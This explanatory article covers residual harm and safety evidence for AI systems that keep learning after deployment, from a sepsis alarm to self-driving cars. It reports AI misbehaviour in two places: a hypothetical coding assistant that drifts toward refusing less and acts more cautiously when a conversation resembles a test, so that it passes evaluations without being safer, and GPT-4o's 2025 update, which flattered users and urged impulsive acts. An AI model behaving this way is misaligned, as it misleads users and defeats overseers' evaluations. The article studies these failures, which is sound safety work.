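# Residual harm from AI systems that learn after deployment: minimising harm and guaranteeing safety

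## What is residual harm, and when does a system count as learning in use?

Residual harm is the harm that an AI system still causes after its makers and operators have put their chosen safety measures in place. Engineers have dealt with the same problem in cars, aircraft and medical equipment for decades. Machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, makes the problem harder. People use these programs in situations that nobody considered when collecting the examples. Some programs also keep learning while in use, so the version now running may differ from the one that was tested.

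An imaginary hospital uses an alarm that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alarm computes a score for each patient from pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results, and sounds when the score passes a threshold. A nurse then decides whether to call a doctor. Every week the hospital retrains the alarm on its own records and replaces the old version with the new one.

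### Hazard, harm and risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. This definition is fairly narrow, and a wrongly refused loan would not obviously count. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation exposes somebody or something to a hazard, and a hazardous event is one that can cause harm.

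In the hospital, the hazard is that the alarm's score can be wrong. The hazardous situation is a patient developing sepsis on a ward where staff have come to rely on the alarm. The hazardous event is the alarm failing to sound for that patient, and the harm is the organ damage that earlier treatment would have prevented.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether the hazardous event happens, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. For example, a nurse who notices that a patient looks grey and confused may be able to avoid or limit the damage. The same alarm with the same code therefore carries more risk on an understaffed ward than on a well-staffed one.

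The guide does not specify how to combine probability and severity. A common choice is to multiply each outcome's probability by its severity and add up the results, which gives the expected harm. This puts a thousand bruises and one death on a single scale, which many people reject, partly because a death cannot be undone. For learning systems, the relevant meaning of catastrophe is any harm that cannot be undone, whatever its size, including the death of one patient.

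Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safety measures are in place. People estimate it in advance, with some margin of error, whereas residual harm is what happens to patients. A hospital can correctly estimate that the residual risk is low and still lose a patient. It can also badly underestimate the risk and, by luck, see little harm that year, which is arguably more worrying because nothing prompts anyone to recheck the estimate.

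ISO/IEC state that all products contain hazards and therefore carry some residual risk, and they define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". That level also depends on cost and on the balance between absolute safety and what engineers can achieve, so it needs review whenever better protection becomes affordable. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), a risk-management standard for medical equipment, requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level, so two manufacturers of sepsis alarms could set different levels and both follow the standard. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical-device regulators, also requires manufacturers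 to show that a device's clinical benefits outweigh its residual risks.

Wherever the limit on harm is set, several risks have to stay under it at the same time. For example, a lower alert threshold would catch more sepsis but set off more false alarms, and staff who hear too many false alarms stop responding to the real ones.

Two documents about the same alarm may use the word "risk" to mean different things. ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), a final draft of guidance on machine learning in medical equipment, notes that general AI standards use it for the effect of uncertainty on objectives, a meaning that suits business planning. The draft also notes that nobody can estimate a probability for some machine-learning risks, and it advises manufacturers to judge those by the severity of the possible harm alone. This rule probably matters more for a system that keeps changing, since a probability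 measured on last month's version is a less reliable guide to this month's. Manufacturers should also count silent failures, according to the draft, where the device goes wrong without any sign to the user, as when it misses a sepsis case and the nurse sees the same output as for a healthy patient.

### Chance and ignorance

Some of the remaining risk comes from chance and some from ignorance. Burton and McDermid (2023) define the usual technical terms in *Closing the gaps*, a report on automated driving safety. Aleatoric uncertainty is the inherent randomness of the physical world, and epistemic uncertainty comes from inadequacies in the models people use to interpret it. Chance is, at least apparently, why two patients with the same chart may fare differently. An example of ignorance is when nobody knows how well the alarm works on patients over ninety.

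Textbooks often add that ignorance is the part which more data will remove. This turns out to be wrong, or at any rate incomplete, and the mistake matters for a system whose whole remedy is more data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, starts from the standard bookkeeping. Let Y be the outcome to predict, D the data so far, and J some hidden fact about the world. Then, on average,

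H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The left side is the total uncertainty about the outcome. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the hidden fact, so it measures chance. The last term, called mutual information, is the uncertainty that knowing the hidden fact would remove, so it measures ignorance.

Suppose somebody flips a fair coin and hides the result, J. In red cases the outcome is a fresh coin flip, independent of J, while in blue cases the outcome equals J. All the training data are red, and the task is to predict a blue case. A million red records leave one bit of uncertainty, just as zero records would. All of it is ignorance, because one blue record would remove it, so the equation becomes 1 = 0 + 1.

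More of the same data can remove some of a system's ignorance, but the rest requires data from somewhere else. If the hospital has treated only adults, another year of weekly retraining on adults may do little to prepare the alarm for the children's ward that opens next spring. Data on adults is still somewhat informative about children, so the hospital's problem is less severe than the one in the coin example. Young also works out a mixed case, in which a small share η of the records is blue. The uncertainty then falls, but the number of records needed grows as 1/η. If one patient in ten thousand has a rare condition, an alarm that receives a few hundred new records a week will learn almost nothing about it for a long time.

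The software also won't reliably indicate gaps in what it has learned. Engineers often estimate these gaps by training several copies of a model and measuring how much their predictions disagree. Young proves that under some kinds of training, this disagreement shrinks to zero even though the gaps remain as large as before.

*Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, argues that the border between chance and ignorance also depends on the choice of model. If an alarm takes only pulse and temperature, two patients may give it identical inputs, and their different outcomes then look like chance. With a blood test added, some of that apparent chance turns out to have been ignorance. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and recommends replacing the two terms with an analysis that starts from the decision at stake. That proposal has some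 merit, but the old distinction is still useful to the hospital because it separates the errors worth spending research money on from those the ward will have to catch.

Uncertainty also arises outside the model. Burton and McDermid distinguish uncertainty about what safe behaviour would be (such as how early a sepsis warning must come to count as a success), uncertainty about how the technology will perform, and uncertainty about whether the evidence for safety is complete. They also allow for unknown unknowns, which are gaps that neither the system nor the people checking it have detected, and that only something outside the system can expose.

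### Frozen systems and learning systems

A frozen system is one whose learned parts do not change between official releases. Freezing makes testing easier, but the conditions in which the system is used keep changing. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of an imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed at a hospital that serves military veterans or a rural area. Machine learning tends to achieve a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases, so errors increase wherever those cases become common. Systems can also learn unreliable shortcuts, as when a program for telling bears from dogs relied on the snow in the background.

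The National Academies add that many applications are "open worlds", where new things turn up even within the conditions the designers planned for. For example, a new disease can appear on an ordinary ward. They conclude that systems in such places have to adapt continually. Freezing a system therefore doesn't eliminate harm, because it prevents bad learning but lets the system become outdated.

Some systems that seem fixed also change after deployment. IMDRF warns that a device can get worse because another company has changed a general-purpose model inside it. Clinicians who rely on a device for long enough may also lose the skill to notice when it is wrong, and no test on the day of installation could detect this.

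Other systems change through retraining on deployment data, which are the inputs, user reactions and outcomes from real use. Engineers collect the data, train a new version and release it. Each version stays fixed while in service, so in principle someone can check it before release. A system may instead change continuously, with each new patient, so there is no finished version to check and the checks have to cover the learning process itself. The ISO draft also distinguishes planned retraining from continuous learning.

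"Learning" has more than one meaning here, which can mislead. In the broad sense, a learning system is any system that changes lastingly in response to deployment data, whether it updates weekly or every second. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* uses "learning AI" only for systems that adapt while operating. It calls all other AI systems "learned AI", including those that their designers retrain on in-service data, provided that each new version goes through safety assurance.

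One label is not enough for the sepsis alarm because it is frozen between weekly releases but learns over a year, going through about fifty-two versions. How this affects safety depends on what happens between versions. If engineers examine each new version properly, the alarm is close to an ordinary product with frequent releases. If each new version goes live automatically on Sunday night, the alarm differs from a continuously changing one mainly by changing in larger steps.

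### What can change in an agent

In the alarm, learning fairly clearly changes the numbers inside the model. An agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions over many steps, often with tools and a stored memory, can change in more places. Most current agents consist of a large language model (a model trained on huge amounts of text) and ordinary software around it.

- The weights are the model's internal numbers, which training sets. Changing them can affect behaviour on any task, including tasks that have nothing to do with the new data, and the change is hard for a person to read. Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, has updated the weights of one model from its users' sessions as often as every five hours.
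- The context is the text in front of the model during a piece of work: instructions, documents, earlier steps. It normally disappears when the session ends. A context that runs for months, though, works much like a memory.
- The memory is whatever the agent stores outside the model and looks up later, such as notes on a user's preferences or on a past mistake. Notes in plain language are easy to inspect. Some designs store strings of numbers instead, which are not.
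- The surrounding program (engineers often call it the scaffold) decides when to call the model, how to split up a task and what to do with the answers.
- The tools are the means by which the agent acts, for instance a web browser, a database connection or a small program that the agent wrote for itself last week.

An update is any lasting change to a system's weights, memory, surrounding program or tools, so an agent with frozen weights can still be a learning system. A hospital assistant that saves the note "Dr Lee prefers no alerts after midnight" has learned from use, and the note may remain after Dr Lee leaves the hospital.

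### Two things a designer can promise

One aim is a guarantee, which is a proved statement about behaviour that holds if its stated assumptions hold. The statement often puts a limit on a probability. For the alarm, it might be that if next week's patients are a random draw from the same population as the patients in the test records, then, with probability at least 95% over the choice of those records, the new version will miss no more than one septic patient in ten. This guarantee still allows a good deal of harm. It also doesn't apply in a week when a flu outbreak fills the ward with a different sort of patient, because the proof, though still correct, assumes that the population hasn't changed.

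Someone therefore has to know whether the assumptions hold. According to the National Academies, a safety guarantee requires the system to stay within the operating conditions its designers specified, and ideally a detector would stop it from running outside them. A detector that relies on machine learning will make mistakes too.

The other aim, harm minimisation, is to make expected and worst-case harm as small as practicable without claiming that either is zero. The promise may be only that there will be less harm than before. Burton and McDermid cite a French rule of this type that requires a new system to be, overall, at least as good as the one it replaces. The promise may also be a specific level of safety, such as the target they mention from European rules on automated driving of about one hazardous event in ten million hours. Promising less harm requires a fair baseline, and a new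 alarm that is as good overall can still be worse for one group of patients. Promising a specific level requires enough observation to tell whether the system meets it, and Burton and McDermid doubt that past data can show this while the system and its surroundings are both changing.

Expected harm and worst-case harm can also change in opposite directions. An update might reduce the number of missed cases on an average day but, once every few years, silence the alarm for a whole ward.

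Minimising harm and guaranteeing safety are compatible aims, since a designer can prove a limit on one kind of harm and try to reduce the rest. For example, an engineer might prove that a hospital's software never suppresses an alert when blood pressure falls below a fixed value, assuming that the sensor works. For every other patient, the engineer might try to make this week's version miss fewer cases than last week's. Researchers disagree about how much a proof can cover once a system is deployed.

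## Why can testing before release not settle how a system will behave?

Instead of proving that a system is safe, engineers can run it many times before release, count the failures and extrapolate. This works well for frequent failures in stable conditions, but badly for rare failures or new conditions, even if the system never changes after release. A system that keeps learning may also change into one that nobody tested.

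### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean record takes a lot of luck. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which that luck would come up one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A system with a failure probability above this bound would pass all n trials less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that a particular system that passes has a 95% chance of having a failure probability below the bound.

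If the hospital's sepsis alarm catches all 30 septic patients in a test, its miss rate is probably no worse than one in ten. To claim a rate no worse than one in a thousand, the hospital would need to test the alarm on 3,000 septic patients with no misses, which would take ten years at 300 septic patients a year. The cases also have to be independent, because thirty patients from the same flu outbreak provide less evidence than thirty unrelated ones.

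Aviation asks for far more. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. This sounds excessive, but they point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over thirty years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, showing that one system meets the target takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 342,000 years. (The airliner requirement leaves software faults out of the figure, an exemption that Littlewood and Strigini consider unreasonable.)

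*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993), starts from a target ten times stricter, one failure per billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but budgets rarely allow more than ten copies, and one failure is a poor basis for estimating a rate anyway.

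Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of saving time. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment that they reanalysed, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

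The other is to test faster than real time. Testing a system that receives one input a day would take only 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli doubt that this helps much in practice, because slow systems usually do more work per input and somebody has to determine whether each answer was right. For the sepsis alarm, checking the answers is probably the harder part.

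Extrapolating from test results is unreliable because the faults that cause frequent errors are fixed early, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A tester will almost never encounter such a fault, but a thousand copies in service will together encounter it about once every five years.

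They also argue that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and then watches it run for t hours without failing, should give it even odds of running another t hours. Anyone who is confident of a million failure-free hours after only a thousand hours of testing must have more or less believed in them beforehand. Such a belief is sometimes well founded. Engineers trust a bridge under light traffic once it has carried a heavy load, because strain increases smoothly with weight. Software can behave quite differently on two nearly identical inputs, so this reasoning mostly fails for it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

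### The miles a self-driving car would need

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the rule of three to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

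That is the most favourable case, in which the cars kill no one. If they do sometimes kill people but are 20% safer than human drivers, reliably detecting the difference takes about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars. Detecting a 5% difference takes 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also make the test easier by treating the human death rate as fixed and known, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

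More common harms are much easier to measure. The failure-free distance for reported injuries is only 3.9 million miles, about two months' driving, so pre-release testing can provide useful evidence about injuries but very little about deaths.

Ten years later, there is evidence from real driving. The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. An independent study, covered by TechSpot in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. These differences could be detected without billions of miles of driving because they are so large and because serious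 injuries are more common than deaths.

This seems to meet the challenge, but Waymo's cars covered that distance after release, with passengers in them. Nobody could have known the result beforehand from test driving. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) observes that new types of self-driving car are commonly introduced on a small scale, then expanded if nothing surprising happens. But Waymo's first 7 million miles were too few to show anything about fatal crashes. Its published comparison still counts deaths together with serious injuries, and the cities it covers get no appreciable snow.

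### When the setting differs from the test

Snow is a different problem from sample size because all the calculations above assume that the test resembles real use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability is always relative to a particular environment. Machine learning depends on the same assumption. The National Academies note that its traditional theory assumes a single, unchanging source of data and breaks down when the source changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications".

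Distribution shift comes in several kinds. To tell them apart, we can write x for a patient's chart and y for the outcome, sepsis or no sepsis.

- In covariate shift, the mix of charts changes but the rule linking chart to outcome does not. In symbols, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. The alarm moves to a ward with older patients, but any given chart, age included, means what it always meant.
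- In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, while septic patients look the way septic patients always did: P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. A winter outbreak can do this.
- In concept shift, the rule itself changes. Suppose many patients start taking a new heart drug that slows the pulse, and the alarm has no record of who takes it. A normal pulse is now less reassuring than it was.
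- Sometimes the new inputs lie outside the old range altogether, as when an alarm trained on adults starts scoring infants.

Label shift can change how likely an alert is to be correct, even if the alarm itself stays the same. Suppose the alarm catches 80% of septic patients and goes off for 10% of the others. If 2% of patients have sepsis, about one alert in seven is correct. If an outbreak raises the share to 10%, nearly half are correct. Nurses who had learned before the outbreak to treat alerts as probably false would be making a serious mistake if they continued to do so.

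Concept shift is the hardest kind of shift to notice. Patients' charts may look exactly as they did last year, so a program that checks only the inputs will miss the change. It can be detected only by comparing the system's predictions with what happened to the patients.

A standard result, which Tian (2024) sets out in *Lecture 2*, limits how badly a model can do in a new setting. With high probability,

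new error ≤ best old error + sampling term + change in the rule + change in the inputs.

The best old error is the lowest error that any available model could achieve in the old setting. The sampling term shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of old records. The last two terms measure how much the labelling rule and the mix of inputs have changed, and adding old records does not reduce them. Estimating the change in the rule requires outcomes from the new setting, which the hospital usually lacks on opening day.

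### Why adaptation needs assumptions

Perhaps a cleverer method could adapt without those outcomes, using the hospital's many old records with diagnoses and the new ward's charts without them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied three assumptions that might make this work: the old and new inputs are similar, the rule linking input to outcome is the same, and some available model does well in both settings.

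*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that a model adapted to a new setting can, with high probability, be wrong more than half the time, even if the rule linking inputs to correct outputs is unchanged and the inputs are similar to those in the old setting. The same is true if the rule is unchanged and some model does well in both settings. The survey adds that assuming an unchanged rule cannot replace either of the other two assumptions, and is redundant once both of them hold. This is surprising because an unchanged rule is the assumption people usually make.

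A simple case shows why some assumption is needed. Suppose two possible worlds have identical old records and identical charts for new patients, and the new charts look like nothing in the old records. Each new patient has sepsis in one world and is healthy in the other. Within each world, the same rule applies to old and new patients. Any method receives the same data in both worlds, so it makes the same predictions. Each prediction about a new patient is right in one world and wrong in the other, so the two error rates add up to 100%, and in at least one world the method is wrong at least half the time. The published theorems are stronger and cover cases where the available models can barely distinguish the old inputs from the new.

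A popular remedy for covariate shift is to give extra weight to the old records that most resemble the new patients. Ben-David and colleagues show that this reweighting can help a lot on one task and do great damage on another, even when the two tasks look identical in the training data. A team therefore cannot tell from those data whether reweighting will help or harm.

*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) argues that adaptation should still be achievable under covariate shift when the new inputs fall mostly within the range of the old ones. That condition could reasonably hold for a ward of older adults but is unlikely to hold for infants. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. But most of it can be unlabelled data from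 the new setting, which for the hospital means charts without diagnoses, and these are easy to collect.

### What the specification leaves out

Besides lacking data, developers often lack a clear definition of the task. Burton and McDermid describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. They trace it to three causes: an environment too complex to describe fully, a system whose parts and users interact unpredictably, and the transfer of decisions from people who understand the context to a machine that does not.

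The sepsis alarm has a gap of the third sort. Its specification requires an alert whenever the score passes the threshold, but the staff want to hear about patients they can still help. A dying patient who has chosen to receive only comfort care may set off the alarm all night. A nurse would know not to keep alerting the staff, even without a written rule. Testers who compare the alarm with its specification will record each of its alerts as a success.

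ISO 21448, a standard for car makers, covers part of this problem by dealing with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. It uses the term "triggering conditions" for situations that expose a system's weaknesses, such as glare that blinds a camera. Developers search for these conditions, then redesign the system or restrict where it may drive, and finally argue that the conditions they haven't found are unlikely to matter. Burton and McDermid object that the standard gives no guidance on how many unknown conditions are acceptable, and that some will inevitably remain in complex systems. Combinations of circumstances that are each harmless alone are the hardest to predict. Burton and McDermid therefore want systems that can cope with unforeseen events as well as pass tests on foreseen ones.

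### When the tested version is no longer in use

A frozen system at least stays the same as the one that was tested. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from Oxford AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot to show what happens when a system keeps learning. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes, and writes secure code by default. If its weights are frozen, those findings hold until the next version, which the evaluators can also test.

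If CodeBot's weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, then over six months it might learn a lot about breaking into computers from security researchers with legitimate questions. It might also refuse less, even if nobody attacks it. Users who object to a refusal are mostly honest professionals, so a model that learns from their satisfaction gradually learns to give way. It might even become more cautious when a conversation resembles a test. The original report would then describe a version of CodeBot that nobody uses any more. Oxford AIGI compare this to a half-life, since each interaction may make the report a little less accurate.

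Testing CodeBot continuously may not be enough, because if it also learns from the tests, it may learn to pass them without becoming safer. According to the essay, CodeBot's trained tendency to refuse is also stored in the same weights that keep changing, so further learning can overwrite it.

These scenarios are hypothetical, and the essay does not estimate how long an evaluation stays accurate, which is what an operator would most want to know. It also says that continual learning at scale had not yet reached the most advanced models in January 2026. But Cursor has updated a coding model every five hours, which leaves little time for any test result to apply. Besides changes to the weights, saved memories and tools can also alter an agent's behaviour, as experiments have shown. Stephanie Chan's keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) raises the concern that many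 techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single, fixed model.

Change also makes it harder to test a system on enough cases. The rule of three assumes that the failure probability is the same in all n trials, and Butler and Finelli note that a system whose failure probability varies over time requires even more testing. The hospital sees about six septic patients a week. If this week's version of the alarm catches all six, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 39%. (The rule of three would give 50%, but it is only accurate for small probabilities.) A new version is installed on Sunday night, and the count of trials restarts at zero.

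The hospital can carry over evidence from earlier versions only by assuming that the new one is no worse. Littlewood and Strigini discuss this problem for ordinary bug fixes, where a bad fix can do unlimited damage and only a long failure-free run can rule that out. They also consider relying on the record of the process that produces the versions. If a process has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody had an opinion about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After fifty good weekly releases, the chance that the next one is bad is therefore about 1 in 52, which isn't very reassuring for an alarm with fifty-two releases a year. Waymo's 271 million miles are subject to a milder form of the same problem, because the company approves each software release separately, and the total is the best evidence about the next release when that release resembles the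 earlier ones.

### Where more data would help

For a fixed version in stable conditions, time is the only obstacle to showing by testing that the system is safe enough. More trials lower the upper bound on its failure rate, and a large enough fleet will eventually run enough of them to reach the required level.

When conditions change, more of the same data may not help, as with the hospital that had treated only adults. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues, about crash statistics, that more data improve an evaluation only when they reduce uncertainty about how the observations relate to the claim. Another ten million miles in Phoenix would provide little evidence for a claim about driving in snow. For the children's ward, the most useful data are diagnoses from that ward, and most of those will arrive after the alarm is in use there.

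Other uncertainties need an assumption or a decision. Records of this week's alarm, however many, can't put a bound on next week's errors unless something limits how much one update can change the alarm. Records also can't settle whether a dying patient should set off an alert, because that is for the staff to decide.

The hospital can make some assumptions true, for instance by keeping the alarm off the children's ward or by rejecting any update that changes too many of the alarm's scores. It has less control over whether next month's patients will resemble last month's, and can only watch for a change while the alarm is running.

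## How does learning from users and outcomes produce harm?

A hospital alert that works changes what happens to the patient, and so changes the records the hospital uses to train the next version. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs alter the data it later learns from. Companies that train chatbots on users' reactions have a different problem, because people may approve of answers that are bad for them. Any system that learns from the public can also receive misleading data, sometimes supplied on purpose.

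### When treatment hides the disease

Suppose the alarm goes off for 200 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 80 of the 200 would develop sepsis, so 40% of the alerts are correct. Doctors treat all 200 and prevent 60 of the 80 cases, so the records show sepsis in only 20 of the 200. The alarm's apparent precision, the share of its alerts that look correct, drops to 10%, even though its alerts led to treatment that spared 60 people from sepsis.

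The next version trains on these records, in which patients with such charts seem to have a 10% risk. If the alarm sounds only above a predicted risk of 20%, it now stays silent for all 200. Unless a nurse notices them some other way, 80 develop sepsis. The new records show a 40% risk, so the version trained on them sounds the alarm again. If a hospital retrained each week on only the latest week's records, the alarm for these patients would be on one week and off the next.

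Retraining on the older records as well makes the alarm steadier. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes research in which retraining on the full history withstood feedback loops better than updating on recent data alone. In this example, though, using the full history only delays the failure. Once the hospital has used the alarm for twice as long as its earlier records cover, the average risk falls below the 20% threshold and the alarm goes silent. The average then hovers around the threshold, and the alarm is silent one week in three.

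There is evidence that alerts change treatment. According to *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), a sepsis alert called TREWS made clinicians more likely to order antibiotics and quicker to do so. Nobody can know what would have happened to the treated patients without the drugs. Leaving them out of the records doesn't solve the problem, because doctors tend to treat the patients at highest risk, so those who remain are healthier than average.

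The evidence that retraining does damage once people have acted on a model's predictions comes from simulation. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues used 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate doctors acting on a model that predicts death (*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*). With the share of deaths it caught held at 90%, the model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly predicted would survive, fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining, depending on how often doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked.

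One model can also distort the data used to train another. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, a hospital's summary of the same study, explains that preventing sepsis also prevents deaths that would have followed it, so a model later built to predict death will be trained on altered records. In the simulation, a death model built after a kidney-injury model was in use lost 8% to 15% of specificity.

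*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) points out that a hospital may abandon a useful alarm because preventing the events it predicts makes it look inaccurate. The paper also describes the opposite loop, in which a harmful model looks accurate. In its hypothetical example, a model predicts survival in severe lung failure, and doctors withhold ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, from anyone with less than a 10% chance of surviving. The model gives a stem-cell transplant patient 9%, so the patient goes without ECMO and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0% for similar patients. It would look very accurate if its predictions were compared with what happened.

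If a hospital stops retraining, the alarm becomes outdated. The 2025 review reports that retrained models did better than fixed ones in simulations of the COVID-19 pandemic's effect on sepsis prediction. Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may need to record when staff have used a model. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning some units to work without the model, to show what happens when staff don't have it. They concede that such trials are slow, expensive and sometimes unethical.

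### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave these loops a general theory. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Let θ stand for a model's weights and D(θ) for the data that appear while that model is in use. Retraining then means

next θ = the θ with the lowest average error on data from D(current θ).

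A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The measure of error must curve upwards at a rate of at least γ, which gives it a single minimum, and its slope must change at a rate of at most β. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is below one. If the data react too strongly for this ratio to stay below one, or if the error measure lacks either property, retraining can fail to converge.

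The alarm with a 20% threshold violates the condition. Moving a score from 19.9% to 20.1% changes the treatment of 200 people, so no limit ε exists. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar toy example, in which successive versions alternate between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

Things go better if doctors respond gradually. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a simple case in which the observed outcome is a fixed part plus b times the prediction. Retraining settles if b lies between −1 and 1. For the 200 patients, we might have

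observed risk = 40% − 0.75 × predicted risk.

If the first version predicts a 40% risk of sepsis, doctors treat vigorously and 10% of patients develop it. The second version predicts 10%, so doctors treat less vigorously and 32.5% develop it. The third version predicts 32.5%, the next two predict 15.6% and 28.3%, and the predictions eventually settle near 22.9%.

At that point the alarm is accurate and retraining no longer changes it, but about 46 of the 200 patients now develop sepsis, compared with 20 when the alarm predicted what would happen without treatment. Perdomo and colleagues warn that a stable model may not have the lowest error. A hospital also wants few patients to become sick, which is a different goal from low error.

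Hardt also shows how to measure the strength of the loop, b. In the example, the prediction first fell by 30 points and then rose by 22.5, so b is −0.75, the ratio of the second change to the first. Two retrainings are enough to measure b, provided that nothing else changed in the meantime. A penalty on large predictions can stabilise even a strong loop, but in this example a penalty weighted equally with the error term would settle the prediction at 14.5% while 29% of the patients fell ill. The hospital would have to correct for this gap, which requires knowing b.

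A similar loop arises when developers train language models on text that earlier models wrote. Researchers worry that rare material disappears a little more with each round, which they call model collapse. Hardt cites work in which adding fresh human-written text, or keeping the old text, stabilised the process.

### When users approve of a bad answer

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

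OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trained with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated answers more likely. It rated answers by several reward signals, such as correctness and safety, and the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes, including changes to memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

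The tests before release gave little warning. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared two versions on different users, and those who tried the new version seemed to like it. The test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was unlikely to reveal that users were approving of answers that were bad for them. OpenAI released the update to everyone between 24 and 25 April. The problem was clear by Sunday the 27th, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

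OpenAI's accounts show that the behaviour changed, that the update included the new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the tests missed the problem. But OpenAI changed several things at once and reports no experiment that separates their effects, so the accounts don't show whether the ratings caused the change.

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) came closer to isolating the cause in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the training gave to "Love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to a message. They then gave each version at least a million real prompts.

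| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

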